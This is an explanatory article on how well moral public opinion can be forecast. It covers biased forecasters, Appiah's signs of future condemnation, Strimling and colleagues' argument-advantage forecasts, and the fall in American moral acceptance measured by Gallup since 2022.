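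On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as using the historical average, assuming the latest figure would change in no particular direction, or extending a straight-line trend. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams tended to be more accurate if they had expertise in the topic, included members from several disciplines, used simpler models or based their forecasts on past data.

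The topics closest to moral opinion were racial and gender bias, but a measure of bias is not a measure of moral judgement, since a person can show bias on a test while believing that discrimination is wrong. The year was also unusual, with a pandemic and mass protests after the police killing of George Floyd. Experts might do better in calmer times, but so might the simple rules. A one-year contest also doesn't show who would forecast best over twenty years, when knowing why opinion changes might matter more.

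The tournament still gives forecasters a reason to distrust an expert who confidently predicts where opinion is going but has no record of past forecasts. Even methods designed for moral opinion have only modestly outperformed the forecast of no change. On 60 moral questions in 2021, both methods that Strimling and colleagues tried reduced the typical error from about 5.7 points to 5.4.

### Expecting others to come round

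People's own moral views may bias their forecasts of moral opinion. Todd Rogers, Don Moore and Michael Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, found that people expect others to move towards their own views. The pattern appeared in several cultures and for political views, scientific beliefs and tastes in entertainment. It was stronger than the better-known tendency to overestimate how many others already agree, and general optimism did not explain it.

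If supporters and opponents of the death penalty both expect to gain ground, at least one side must be wrong. The judges who each predicted that later generations would condemn the other side's abortion rulings may have made this mistake, although one of them could turn out to be right.

The effect was strongest when people thought their view was objectively correct. Moral views may be especially prone to it, because research cited by Rehren found that people treated ethical statements as almost as objective as statements of physical fact. Someone who thinks eating meat is objectively wrong may expect others to realise this eventually.

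*Predicting Future Morality* is an online discussion prompted by Robin Hanson's suggestion that circumstances drive moral change. One contributor describes how this bias can look like analysis. A forecaster decides that people reject her view only because it is hard to act on, and concludes that they will accept it once acting on it becomes easier. Several predictions in the discussion could have this form, such as the claim that vegan ethics will spread once people can buy meat grown without animals. The contributor suggests asking whether the forecaster can name anything she thinks is wrong that more people will come to accept because circumstances change.

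Ilya Somin expected forced labour to gain acceptance even though he opposes it, so his prediction passes this test. It could still be wrong, since pessimists can be biased too. But a forecaster whose predictions all match her hopes should compare them with the predictions of someone who hopes for the opposite. If supporters of a policy expect 70% approval in ten years and opponents expect 50%, averaging the two forecasts would remove the bias, provided both sides exaggerate by about the same amount.

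The contributor also recommends looking for past cases in which a theory would have predicted a moral change that didn't happen. For instance, a theory that wealth makes people more tolerant should account for wealthy societies that stayed intolerant as well as those that became more tolerant.

### Forecasting one's own views

People may also underestimate how much they themselves will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than people ten years younger predicted. For example, forty-year-olds remembered changing more in their thirties than thirty-year-olds expected to. The researchers called this the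 *end of history illusion*, because people seemed to think they had just become the person they would always be.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that such a gap can appear even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a man rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10, and in ten years he is equally likely to rate it at 3 or 7. Even if he knows he will move by two points, he doesn't know in which direction, so his best single forecast is 5. In ten years he will correctly report that his rating has changed by two points. If researchers compare current ratings with predicted and remembered ones, a thousand people like him will appear to predict no change and report a great deal. The objection has less force against questions that ask people directly how much they expect to change.

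People may also misremember their past values and exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared remembered changes in personality with changes recorded by a survey that had measured the same people years apart, and found that the two were similar in size. But people may remember how shy they were more accurately than what they thought about divorce.

For moral opinions in particular, expecting little change may be realistic. If lasting changes are as rare among adults as Kiley and Vaisey found, most people over thirty who expect to keep their view of abortion for the next few years are right. They are more likely to be wrong when they expect everyone else to adopt it.

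### Appiah's three signs

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah offered a way to forecast moral condemnation that does not depend on the forecaster's own opinion of a practice. In *What will future generations condemn us for?* (2010), an essay in the *Washington Post*, he looked back at practices that people now condemn, such as slavery, and proposed three signs that a current practice is heading the same way:

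1. People have already heard the arguments against it.
2. Its defenders tend not to offer moral arguments, and appeal instead to tradition, human nature or necessity.
3. Its supporters avoid learning facts that would force them to confront what they are taking part in.

Appiah thought four features of contemporary life showed these signs: the American prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of elderly people in institutions, and damage to the environment.

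The signs are more specific than a general faith in progress, and each has a plausible explanation. If arguments against a practice are already circulating, critics do not have to invent them. If people defend the practice as necessary, that defence can fail when someone finds a substitute. People who avoid the facts about it may already suspect that it is wrong, and could change their minds once the facts become hard to ignore.

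But Appiah's evidence has the same gap as Rice's list of lasting reforms, because his essay does not look for practices that showed the signs and survived. Suppose 20 of 100 practices with all three signs become widely condemned within fifty years, compared with 10 of 100 practices without them. The signs would then double the chance of condemnation, but a forecaster who predicted condemnation whenever she saw all three would be wrong four times out of five.

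At least some practices may have survived despite showing signs that they would be condemned. Medieval Christians knew the arguments against lending money at interest, and its defenders often said that trade could not do without it. Most people in historically Christian countries now accept the practice. Plutarch and Porphyry argued against eating animals in antiquity, and people have defended it ever since as natural, traditional or necessary, usually without watching the slaughter. Someone who noticed these signs in the third century and predicted that eating animals would be generally condemned would so far have been wrong.

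Appiah could reply that people will eventually condemn meat-eating, or at least industrial farming. That may be true, but the signs need a time limit before anyone can score them, because without one a practice's survival could never count against them.

They would also need clearer definitions. Slaveholders in the American South defended slavery on moral as well as economic grounds, claiming for example that it benefited the people they enslaved. An observer in 1840 might therefore have decided that slavery lacked the second sign, even though Appiah uses slavery to illustrate it. A forecaster has to classify a defence before knowing which side will win, without the hindsight that makes the slaveholders' arguments easy to dismiss as excuses today. Her own opinion can then again influence her forecast, because people who oppose a practice are likely to find its defenders' moral arguments less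 sincere.

A fair test would start from a list of practices that people disputed at some past date, such as 1900, including ones that are now uncontroversial. Raters would use documents of the time to judge whether each practice showed the three signs, without knowing which practice it was or what became of it. Hiding the practice's identity would be hard, since few raters could read a defence of child labour or of alcohol without recognising the subject. Researchers could avoid this problem by rating current practices and checking what has become of them at a date set in advance.

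## Forecasting moral opinion from survey trends and from arguments

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, who study cultural change, also forecast moral opinion from the arguments people give. Appiah judged for himself whether a practice's defenders had moral arguments, whereas Eriksson and Strimling ask survey participants which arguments fit each side of an issue. In *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion* (2015), they proposed that an argument succeeds only if it appeals to something its audience values, so a group that accepts fewer kinds of argument can gradually pull everyone else towards its own views. They call this account moral argument theory.

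### How arguments could move opinion

Psychologists call arguments about harm, fairness and liberty *individualizing* because they concern what happens to individuals, such as a patient's suffering. They call arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, including appeals to tradition, *binding* because they concern the group and its ideals.

Moral argument theory adds four assumptions:

1. People regularly meet arguments for different opinions, in conversation and in the media.
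2. Liberals and conservatives both find individualizing arguments relevant, but only conservatives give much weight to binding ones.
3. People agree about which arguments can justify which opinion, even if they disagree about the opinion.
4. An argument is more likely to change someone's mind if she finds that kind of argument relevant.

Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, which can persuade anybody, while opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority, which persuade only conservatives. Over many conversations, more people should therefore switch to supporting same-sex marriage than to opposing it.

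An opinion has the *argument advantage* if arguments from harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support its opposite. The theory predicts that such an opinion will spread, and will spread faster the larger its advantage. Where both sides have good arguments of this kind, opinion should move slowly. Strimling gives euthanasia and a ban on pornography as examples in Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*.

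The theory can hold even if people form most of their opinions by intuition and ignore nearly every argument they hear. Public opinion will still shift if the few who do change their minds mostly move in the same direction. But people have to discuss the issue, Strimling told Nautilus.

### Measuring argument advantage

To measure argument advantage, researchers ask participants a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants then see a list of general statements, such as "someone is denied his or her rights", and tick those that justify their answer. They also tick the ones they expect the other side to use. For each individualizing argument, the researchers take the share of participants who ticked it for an opinion and subtract the share who ticked it for the opposite opinion. The average of these differences is the opinion's argument advantage,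 which can range from −1 to 1.

In a hypothetical example, 70% of participants think fairness justifies allowing a practice and 30% think it justifies forbidding it. For liberty the figures are 60% and 20%, and for harm they are 20% and 50%. The differences are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.3, which average about 0.17. Allowing the practice therefore has an argument advantage of about 0.17, and forbidding it has one of about −0.17.

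This calculation does not use the number of people who hold the opinion or whether that number has been growing, so it works for issues that have no past polls to estimate a trend from. For their forecasts of American opinion, Strimling and colleagues already had scores for 75 of the 102 opinions, and they obtained the other 27 scores by surveying about a hundred people on each opinion.

### A model with two groups

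Eriksson and Strimling's mathematical model shows how conservatives could end up following liberals even though arguments from both sides persuade conservatives equally well. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which a share *q* of the population is liberal and the rest is conservative. In each time step, a person has a small probability *d* of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion, and may switch if that opinion differs from their own.

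A conservative switches with probability *s*, whichever opinion she hears defended. A liberal also switches to the advantaged opinion with probability *s*, but switches away from it with the lower probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the argument advantage. Let *lib* and *con* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *all* the share of the whole population, so that *all* = *q* × *lib* + (1 − *q*) × *con*. In each time step:

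change in *lib* = *d* × *s* × [(1 − *lib*) × *all* − (1 − *a*) × *lib* × (1 − *all*)]

change in *con* = *d* × *s* × (*all* − *con*)

In the liberals' equation, the term before the minus sign stands for liberals who adopt the advantaged opinion after meeting someone who holds it, and the term after the minus sign stands for liberals who give it up after meeting someone who doesn't. For conservatives, gains and losses differ only if the share of conservatives who hold the opinion differs from the share of the whole population who hold it.

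Suppose half the population is liberal, half of each group holds the advantaged opinion, *a* is 0.5 and *d* × *s* is 0.1. In the first step, support among liberals rises from 50% to 51.25%, while support among conservatives stays at 50%. In the second step, support rises another 1.2 points among liberals. It also rises 0.06 points among conservatives, who would have stayed at 50% without liberals, because they now hear the advantaged opinion slightly more often than its opposite.

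Change is faster if the advantage is larger or there are more liberals. The equations imply that support for the advantaged opinion cannot settle at a level such as 70%. Conservatives stop moving only when they agree with liberals as often as liberals agree with each other, and liberals then continue to move until nobody is left to persuade. A long fall in support for an advantaged opinion, such as the fall in American acceptance of gay relations since 2022, must therefore have a cause outside the model.

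### Three ways to forecast the same poll

Strimling and colleagues turned the theory into numerical forecasts and compared them with two methods that ignore arguments. All three start from *y*(*T*), the share who hold an opinion in the latest survey, and forecast the share *τ* units of time later:

- No change: *y*(*T* + *τ*) = *y*(*T*)
- Trend: logit(*y*(*T* + *τ*)) = logit(*y*(*T*)) + *c* × *τ*
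- Argument advantage: logit(*y*(*T* + *τ*)) = logit(*y*(*T*)) + (*α* + *β* × *AA*) × *τ*

In the trend forecast, *c* is the opinion's own past drift in log-odds. The argument forecast replaces it with the drift expected for an opinion with argument advantage *AA*. To estimate this expected drift, the researchers plotted the past drifts of many opinions against their argument advantages and fitted a straight line. With data up to 2018, the line's intercept, *α*, was 0.00 and its slope, *β*, was 0.24.

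An opinion with an advantage of 0.2 would then gain 0.048 in log-odds per unit of time. Over four units, support for it would rise from 50% to about 55%, or from 90% to just under 92%.

The argument forecast still depends on past trends, because they determine how fast a given advantage moves opinion, but it uses the trends of all the opinions together. If one unusual poll makes support for gun control appear to be rising quickly, the trend forecast for gun control will be too high, while the line fitted to dozens of opinions will hardly change.

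### Forecasting 2018 after the fact

The researchers first tested the methods on 63 opinions from the 2018 General Social Survey, using only poll results up to the starting year of each forecast. The table gives the mean squared deviation for each method.

| Starting year | No change | Trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| 2012 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| 2014 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 |
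| 2016 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

For forecasts starting from 2010, the typical error was 6.7 percentage points when assuming no change, 5.3 when using trends and 4.5 when using argument advantage. Trends therefore helped predict opinion over the next eight years, and arguments apparently helped more. Over two years, trends and arguments were about equally accurate.

The argument forecast's advantage over a forecast of no change grew over longer periods, as Strimling and colleagues expected. It reduced the squared error by 26% over two years, 32% over four, 44% over six and 56% over eight. But its own error was larger for the six-year forecast from 2012 than for the eight-year forecast from 2010. Its lead over the trend forecast also fell from 7.9 to 2.7. The size of that lead is uncertain because the forecasts started from only four different years and were all scored against the same 2018 survey.

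The researchers also knew a good deal about these trends before they ran the test. In 2019, they and a colleague had published a study of 74 moral issues over 44 years of American polling, up to 2016. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that individualizing arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion on those issues changed. The researchers had already found that argument advantage matched the trends up to 2016, so they had good reason to expect it to do well in a test covering 2010 to 2018.

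### Forecasting 2021 in advance

The forecast for the survey's next wave did not have this problem. Strimling and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their method, predictions and criterion for success before the data came out. They would count the theory as successful if its forecasts had a lower mean squared deviation than a forecast of no change. When the pandemic delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, they increased the predicted changes by half to cover three years instead of two.

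The new wave included 60 of the 102 opinions. The mean squared deviation was 32.7 for the forecast of no change and 29.7 for both the trend and argument-advantage forecasts. The theory passed its test because argument advantage improved on the no-change forecast by about 3, more than sampling error in the polls could easily explain. It did no better than the trend forecast, but the researchers had said beforehand that the two methods were unlikely to show a gap over such a short period.

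Argument advantage correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for trends. If the questions were independent, random guessing would do as well as the argument forecast less than 1% of the time and as well as the trend forecast about 8% of the time. But the 60 questions covered only 21 themes, with several on abortion and several on free speech, so guessing could match the forecasts more often than that.

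Neither method predicted the size of the changes well. Argument advantage accounted for 13% of the variation in how much opinions moved, and trends for 11%. Sampling error in the polls lowers both figures, because no method can predict it.

Accuracy also varied greatly by theme. On homosexuality, the argument forecast had a mean squared deviation of 3.7, compared with 14.9 for a forecast of no change. On whether parents may spank their children, its mean squared deviation was 93.7, a typical miss of almost ten points, compared with 133.6 for no change. On free speech for people who call for military rule, the argument forecast did worse than the no-change forecast, at 160.8 compared with 128.2.

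### Removing the surprises

Two events may have moved opinion suddenly between the surveys. A police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, which led to nationwide protests, and supporters of Donald Trump attacked the Capitol in January 2021. After seeing the results, Strimling and colleagues repeated their analysis without 14 questions they connected to these events. The questions concerned police violence, how society treats African Americans, and free speech for racists and for advocates of military rule.

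For the remaining 46 questions, the mean squared deviation was 21.3 for the forecast of no change, 18.3 for the trend forecast and 15.7 for the argument forecast. The argument forecast now beat the trend forecast by more than sampling error in the polls could easily explain. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 76% of these questions, compared with 61% for the trend forecast, and accounted for 39% of the variation in the size of the changes, compared with 15%.

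The researchers acknowledge that they had not preregistered this analysis. They had some independent grounds for it, because a weekly survey had already found that the protests shifted opinion about the police and discrimination. They also kept questions that had large errors but no obvious link to either event, such as the one on spanking.

But removing these questions improved the theory's results more than those of the other methods. The published averages imply that the forecast from argument advantage was the least accurate of the three on the 14 removed questions, with a mean squared deviation of about 76, compared with 70 for assuming no change since the last poll and 67 for trends. The percentages for direction imply that the argument forecast predicted the direction of change correctly on only about six of them.

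Nobody could have picked out those 14 questions in 2018. Someone who relied on the forecast then would have received all 60 predictions, with no warning that those about free speech for advocates of military rule would be far off. Removing the 14 questions afterwards is a reasonable way to test whether arguments produce slow trends that events sometimes interrupt, but it does not make the original forecast more accurate.

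Hindsight also affects which events seem important enough to justify excluding a question. The pandemic disrupted nearly everybody's life between the two waves and could have changed opinions about suicide or government welfare, yet questions on those themes stayed in. If a forecaster may remove questions after seeing the results, someone else should choose which ones, without knowing how well each forecast did. Better still, the forecaster could say in advance which opinions a riot, a war or a court ruling would be most likely to change, and give those forecasts wider ranges.

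The researchers also published forecasts for every second year up to 2030 and invited others to make better ones from the same data. Comparing these forecasts with later surveys can test the researchers' expectation that sudden events matter less over longer periods.

### Thirty-three issues in 94 societies

If arguments based on harm, fairness and liberty persuade almost everyone, opinion should be moving in similar directions outside the United States too. Strimling and colleagues' global study examined opinion on 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. The issues included divorce, prostitution, lying and whether parents may beat their children, though no society had data on all 33. To measure the argument advantages, the researchers surveyed 965 people in the United States and Greece, and the two countries' scores were almost identical.

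To check whether societies were changing in similar ways, they split them at random into two halves and compared how fast opinion on each issue had changed in each half. They did this 300 times, and the correlation between the halves was never below 0.57. Opinion changed most on homosexuality. On average, the odds that someone thought it justifiable (the share who did divided by the share who did not) almost doubled every ten years, which would take support from 50% to about 66%.

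On the 25 issues with at least three surveys, the correlation between earlier and later changes in opinion was 0.66, so opinion that had moved quickly in one direction tended to keep moving that way. This directly supports forecasting from trends, because it does not depend on any theory about what causes them. The figure may be too low, because the middle survey ends one period and begins the next. If that survey overstates support for an opinion, the earlier rise will look too large and the later one too small. However, the correlation describes averages across many societies, and a trend in a single country could be much less steady.

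Across all the data, argument advantage had a correlation of 0.63 with the speed of change, which means it accounted for about 40% of the differences in speed between issues. In the two smaller preregistered sets, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues and 0.54 for fifteen. But the changes had already happened, so the study shows how well the theory fits past changes and doesn't test its forecasts.

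The theory predicted change best on issues where one side had a large advantage. Opinion moved in the predicted direction on 13 of the 16 issues where the advantage was at least 0.3 for either side, but on only six of the other 17. For example, harm, fairness and liberty count against letting parents beat their children, but acceptance of it rose slightly in the 35 societies with data.

Strimling and colleagues treat the question of whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens as a clear failed prediction. Participants thought that individualizing arguments strongly favoured equal rights, with an advantage of 0.47. According to the theory, support should have grown about as quickly as support for divorce, but it fell. The researchers suggest that the number of migrants had increased and that people may have worried about the economic and social consequences, which a list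 of moral arguments does not capture.

That explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing that the prediction was wrong. It also suggests a wider limit on the theory, which assumes the arguments stay the same and only people's opinions change. For instance, assisted dying might become far more common after a country legalizes it, and people might then judge it differently because the practice had changed. A forecaster would need to predict such developments separately.

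The theory also predicts that opinion moves faster in societies with more moral liberals. The researchers estimated how common moral liberals were in 48 societies, using questionnaires about which moral concerns people considered important. Argument advantage had a stronger effect in the more liberal societies, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true difference could be close to zero.

### Does the score depend on who is asked, and when?

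The forecasts would be circular if people credited the winning side with better arguments. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) tested whether different groups connect the same arguments with the same opinions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because small samples are noisy, two random halves of the same American sample would score only about 0.94. Women and men scored 0.94, and liberals and conservatives scored 0.93.

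People on opposite sides of an issue agreed less. Their agreement score was 0.82 in the United States, where perfect underlying agreement would have given about 0.85 in groups of that size, and 0.53 in Brazil, where it would have given 0.72. People's own opinions therefore seem to influence which arguments they recognise, slightly in the United States and more in Brazil. Asking every participant to tick arguments for both sides reduces but does not remove this influence.

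The date of the survey may matter more. Vartanova and colleagues collected their scores years after 2010, so the forecasts that started from 2010 used information that nobody had at the time. Americans might have connected different arguments with homosexuality in 2010 or in 1980. Years of public debate about equal rights could have taught people to see it as a question of fairness, and scores collected after that debate would partly reflect which side was winning.

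The global study acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages are stable over time. Its indirect evidence is that American opinion trends have been steady, as they would be if stable advantages drove them. But steady trends could have other causes, so this evidence will convince only someone who already accepts the theory. Researchers could test stability directly by repeating the same survey every ten years, or by asking people to classify the arguments in old newspapers and parliamentary debates.

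Hindsight was not a problem for the 2021 forecast, because the researchers had all their scores before the new poll results came out. But in that test, argument advantage did only as well as the trend forecast. It clearly beat trends only in forecasts that may have benefited from hindsight, and in the 2021 results after the researchers removed the 14 questions.

Argument advantage might also predict change only because it identifies the liberal side of each issue. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, note that argument advantage predicts extremely accurately whether an opinion is more popular among liberals or conservatives. Most American moral opinion has become more liberal, so a forecaster might do nearly as well by measuring how far liberals and conservatives disagree on each issue and predicting a shift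 towards the liberals. The 2022 tests compared the theory with a forecast of no change and with each opinion's own trend, but not with this rule.

In the global results, opinions that people justified with binding arguments (loyalty, authority and purity) lost support, with a correlation of −0.65, about as strong as the positive correlation for harm, fairness and liberty. Both results would also appear if people were losing respect for tradition for reasons unrelated to argument, such as growing wealth or weaker religious belief. The 2019 American study gives some reason to prefer the argument theory, since Jansson and Strimling report that binding arguments explained little of the change there.

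### Do the right arguments persuade people?

Jansson and Strimling tested the theory's assumption about persuasion in an experiment with 375 Americans. Participants rated their agreement with nine moral positions on a scale from −100 to 100, then again about a week later. Before the second rating, one group read an individualizing argument for each position, another read a binding argument, and a third read nothing. The individualizing argument against adultery, for example, was that it hurts the betrayed spouse, and the binding argument was that it breaks a commitment.

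The results match the pattern assumed in the model. Liberals who read individualizing arguments moved about nine points further towards the positions than liberals who read nothing, while binding arguments had no detectable effect on them. Conservatives moved about nine points further after individualizing arguments and eight after binding ones, and the difference between those two effects could easily be chance.

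The evidence is still thin. Nine points is a small change on a 200-point scale, and participants gave their second ratings immediately after reading the arguments, so the effect may have disappeared within days. Only a little over half of the people invited completed both surveys. On three of the nine positions, the binding arguments seemed to move liberals and conservatives in the same direction, though the results for single positions were noisy. Earlier experiments also gave mixed results. In one, binding language made liberals more favourable to liberal positions.

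Participants also heard only one side, whereas in an ordinary argument about adultery or military spending, somebody would reply. The theory depends on what happens when people hear both sides over many years. Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in people's answers from one survey to the next are temporary, but the model requires only a few lasting changes.

Eriksson and colleagues looked for signs of this process in everyday life. If discussion moves liberals towards the advantaged opinion, liberals who often discuss politics should be more likely to hold it than liberals who rarely do. American survey data showed this pattern, and it was stronger for opinions with larger advantages. Among conservatives, discussion made little difference, as the model predicts if they hear good arguments on both sides.

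But people choose how often they discuss politics, and committed liberals may discuss it more because of the opinions they already hold. They may also be especially likely to hold the opinions that most clearly divide liberals from conservatives, which tend to have the largest argument advantages. A study that followed the same people over time could show whether their opinions changed after they began to discuss politics more.

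### Generations and education

Opinion can also change as younger people replace older ones, which demographers call cohort replacement. Suppose the adult population stays the same size, and over some period a share *w* of it dies and young adults take their place. The change in overall support is then:

*w* × (support among the young − support among those who died) + (1 − *w*) × (average change among everyone else)

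The term before the plus sign represents cohort replacement, and the term after it represents people changing their minds. In moral argument theory, all change comes from people changing their minds, and the two-group model includes no births or deaths.

Jansson and Strimling argue that American moral opinion has changed too fast for generational differences to explain. Simple arithmetic supports this for acceptance of gay relations, which rose 31 points in Gallup's polls between 2001 and 2022. If a third of adults were replaced in those 21 years, cohort replacement could explain the whole rise only if acceptance were 93 points higher among the new adults than among those who died. A very large gap of 45 points would explain about half the rise.

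Cohort replacement, in which younger generations replace older ones, could still explain slower changes in opinion. By the same arithmetic, a rise of ten points over the same period would need a gap of only 30 points between the generations. Kiley and Vaisey found that cohort replacement explained most of the shift on legal marijuana, so Jansson and Strimling's claim is too broad if it covers every issue.

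Cohort replacement does not explain why younger people hold different views. Arguments might persuade people mainly while they are young. An opinion with an argument advantage would then spread from one generation to the next even if few adults changed their minds. In that case, argument advantage could correctly predict the direction of change even though the two-group model was wrong about how the change happened.

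Rising education can shift overall opinion in a similar way. If graduates are 20 points more likely than other people to support something, and their share of the population grows by ten points, overall support rises by two points even if neither group changes its views. That could explain much of a slow trend, but very little of the change in opinion on gay relations.

Education could also change how people respond to arguments. Vartanova and colleagues found that graduates and non-graduates largely agreed about which arguments fit which opinions, but people who scored lower on a vocabulary test distinguished less sharply between opinions when matching arguments to them. If schooling sharpens those distinctions, rising education might make opinion follow argument advantage more closely. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* extends the theory to differences in cognitive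 ability, but ability is not the same as years of schooling. A link between either and people's opinions would not show that education caused the trends.

No one has yet tested either explanation the way Strimling and colleagues tested their own theory. Someone could use the gaps between age groups and between education groups in the 2010 survey to forecast all 63 opinions for 2018, then check whether the mean squared deviation was below 19.9. If it was, forecasters would not need the survey of arguments.

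The 2021 results weakly suggest that the best method depends on why opinion is changing. On legal marijuana, where cohort replacement had driven most of the earlier shift, the trend forecast was more accurate, with a mean squared deviation of 19.4 against 30.4 for the argument forecast. On homosexuality, where many individuals had changed their minds, the argument forecast was slightly more accurate, at 3.7 against 5.5. The marijuana figures come from a single question, so the contrast could easily be due to chance.

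## The fall in American moral acceptance since 2022

The survey that Strimling and colleagues used to test their forecasts ended in May 2021, when Americans were still becoming more accepting of gay relations. In Gallup's polls, acceptance peaked in 2022 and then fell, so anyone who projected the upward trend from that peak got the direction wrong.

Every May since 2001, Gallup has read Americans a list of behaviours and asked whether each is morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. Acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% in 2023, stayed there through 2025 and was 62% in May 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then slipped to 65% by 2026.

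### Forecasting 2026 from earlier polls

The log-odds rose from −0.405 (40%) to 0.895 (71%) in 21 years, or about 0.062 a year. Four more years at the same rate would bring them to 1.143, or 76%. This trend forecast for 2026 was 14 points too high, while a forecast of no change since 2022 was nine points too high. On same-sex marriage, the line through 1996 and 2022 gives 77%, which was 12 points too high, while a forecast of no change was six points too high.

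The starting year of the trend hardly affects a forecast made in 2022. Lines that start in 2009, 2012, 2016 or 2018 all give between 75% and 77%. Gallup's early changes of wording do not explain the forecast's error, because these lines use only data from 2009 onwards. Gallup asked about "homosexual behavior" until 2004 and "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008, and has used the present wording since 2009.

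The year in which the forecaster makes the prediction matters much more. In this table, every trend starts in 2001 and every forecast is for 2026, when the actual figure was 62%.

| Latest poll used | No-change forecast | Miss (points) | Trend forecast | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 44% | 18 | 60% | 2 |
| 2010 | 52% | 10 | 72% | 10 |
| 2014 | 58% | 4 | 73% | 11 |
| 2018 | 67% | 5 | 77% | 15 |
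| 2022 | 71% | 9 | 76% | 14 |
| 2023 | 64% | 2 | 67% | 5 |

A forecaster in 2006 would have done far better by projecting the trend, even though acceptance later fell. But luck had a lot to do with that forecast missing by only two points. A trend fitted to a few years depends heavily on the error in each poll, so starting it in 2002 instead of 2001 would have given a forecast of 73%, and starting it in 2003 would have given 44%.

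### Which changes could be chance

Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults in May 2026, with a margin of error of ±4 percentage points. It put each moral question to about 750 of them, which widened the margin to ±5. A change between two polls is less certain than either poll's result because it includes the error from both. If one poll has a margin of ±4 and the other ±5, the margin on the difference is √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 points.

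The fall from 64% to 62% in the last year could therefore easily be chance. Assuming the 2022 poll had a margin of about ±4, the nine-point fall since 2022 probably isn't chance, and the seven-point fall between 2022 and 2023 is also larger than chance would normally produce. Support for same-sex marriage has fallen six points since 2022, just outside the margin of about 5.7 points for the difference between two polls of a thousand people. Its three-point fall in the last year is well within that margin.

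Measuring a fall from the highest poll in a series tends to exaggerate it, since the highest reading is likely to include some luck. Average acceptance of gay relations was about 67% in the four polls from 2019 to 2022 and 63.5% in the four since then. This fall is smaller, but it still returns acceptance to its average for 2015 to 2018. An unusually high poll in 2022 does not explain why the trend forecast failed, because a line fitted to all 22 polls up to that year passes through 70% in 2022 and reaches 75% in 2026.

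### Birth control, gambling and births outside marriage

The declines in 2026 went beyond gay relations. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours on its list fell significantly in one year, by six to nine points each. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83%, of having a baby outside marriage from 67% to 58%, and of gambling from 63% to 57%. The other two behaviours were sex between teenagers and cloning animals.

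With 20 behaviours, about one would typically show a statistically significant change by chance, so five significant falls and no significant rises are harder to explain that way. However, the answers came from the same 1,001 people, and an unusually strict sample could have lowered many of the figures together. The drop in acceptance of birth control is the most doubtful evidence of lasting change, because acceptance had stayed close to 90% for years. Gambling and births outside marriage had already been losing acceptance. Gallup put acceptance of gambling at 71% in 2022 and 63% in 2025, and Axios' *Americans' morals hit a puritanical streak* (2026) gives 70% for births outside marriage in both 2022 and 2023.

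Acceptance of the death penalty and of medical testing on animals also fell to record lows, with the death penalty at 52%, down from 63% in 2001. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to accept both, so Americans have not become more conservative on every issue. A forecaster who expected liberal opinions to keep spreading would have been right about these two issues but wrong about birth control.

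### Who changed

Acceptance of gay relations fell most among Republicans. It dropped from 56% in 2022 to 41% in 2023 and 40% in 2024, according to The Hill's *Support for same-sex marriage dips among Republicans* (2024), and Gallup found it at 35% in 2026. From 2022 to 2026, acceptance fell by eight points among independents and hardly changed among Democrats.

The counts in Gallup (2024) imply that about 28% of that year's sample were Republicans and 42% were independents. If those shares stayed the same throughout, the 21-point fall among Republicans would lower the national figure by about six points, and the eight-point fall among independents by about three. Together they would account for the whole nine-point decline, with about a third of it coming from independents.

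Gallup's Megan Brenan told Axios that independents were largely responsible for the declines in acceptance of birth control and births outside marriage. But the figures for each party group come from only a few hundred people, so they are noisy. Between 2025 and 2026, acceptance of divorce fell 14 points among independents and rose 12 among Republicans, while the national figure moved by one point. Those two swings are probably noise, which makes them a poor basis for forecasts.

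### What other surveys found

The General Social Survey asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all (the variable *homosex*). In unweighted counts, 57% of those who chose one of these answers said "not wrong at all" in 2018, 62% in 2021 and 61% in 2022. Extending a straight line in log-odds through the first result, from 1973, and the 2018 result gives a forecast of 62% for 2022. This forecast missed by less than a percentage point, while a forecast of no change since 2018 missed by almost five.

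Strimling and colleagues expected that, from 2022 onwards, forecasts based on arguments would be detectably more accurate than trend forecasts. On this question, the simple trend forecast was already so accurate that there was almost no room for improvement. But Gallup's figure peaked in 2022, so that year's survey could not test whether either method could predict the later fall.

Extrapolating the trend worked less well for same-sex marriage. Burge's *There's A Backlash Against Same-Sex Marriage Among Growing Group Of Christians* uses a series in which support rose 11 points between 2014 and 2018, then slipped by a point to 67% by 2022. Had the earlier pace continued, support would have reached about 77%. The questions about gay relations and gay marriage differ, since a person can see nothing wrong with the first and still oppose the second. A four-year trend is also a weaker basis for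 a forecast than a 45-year one.

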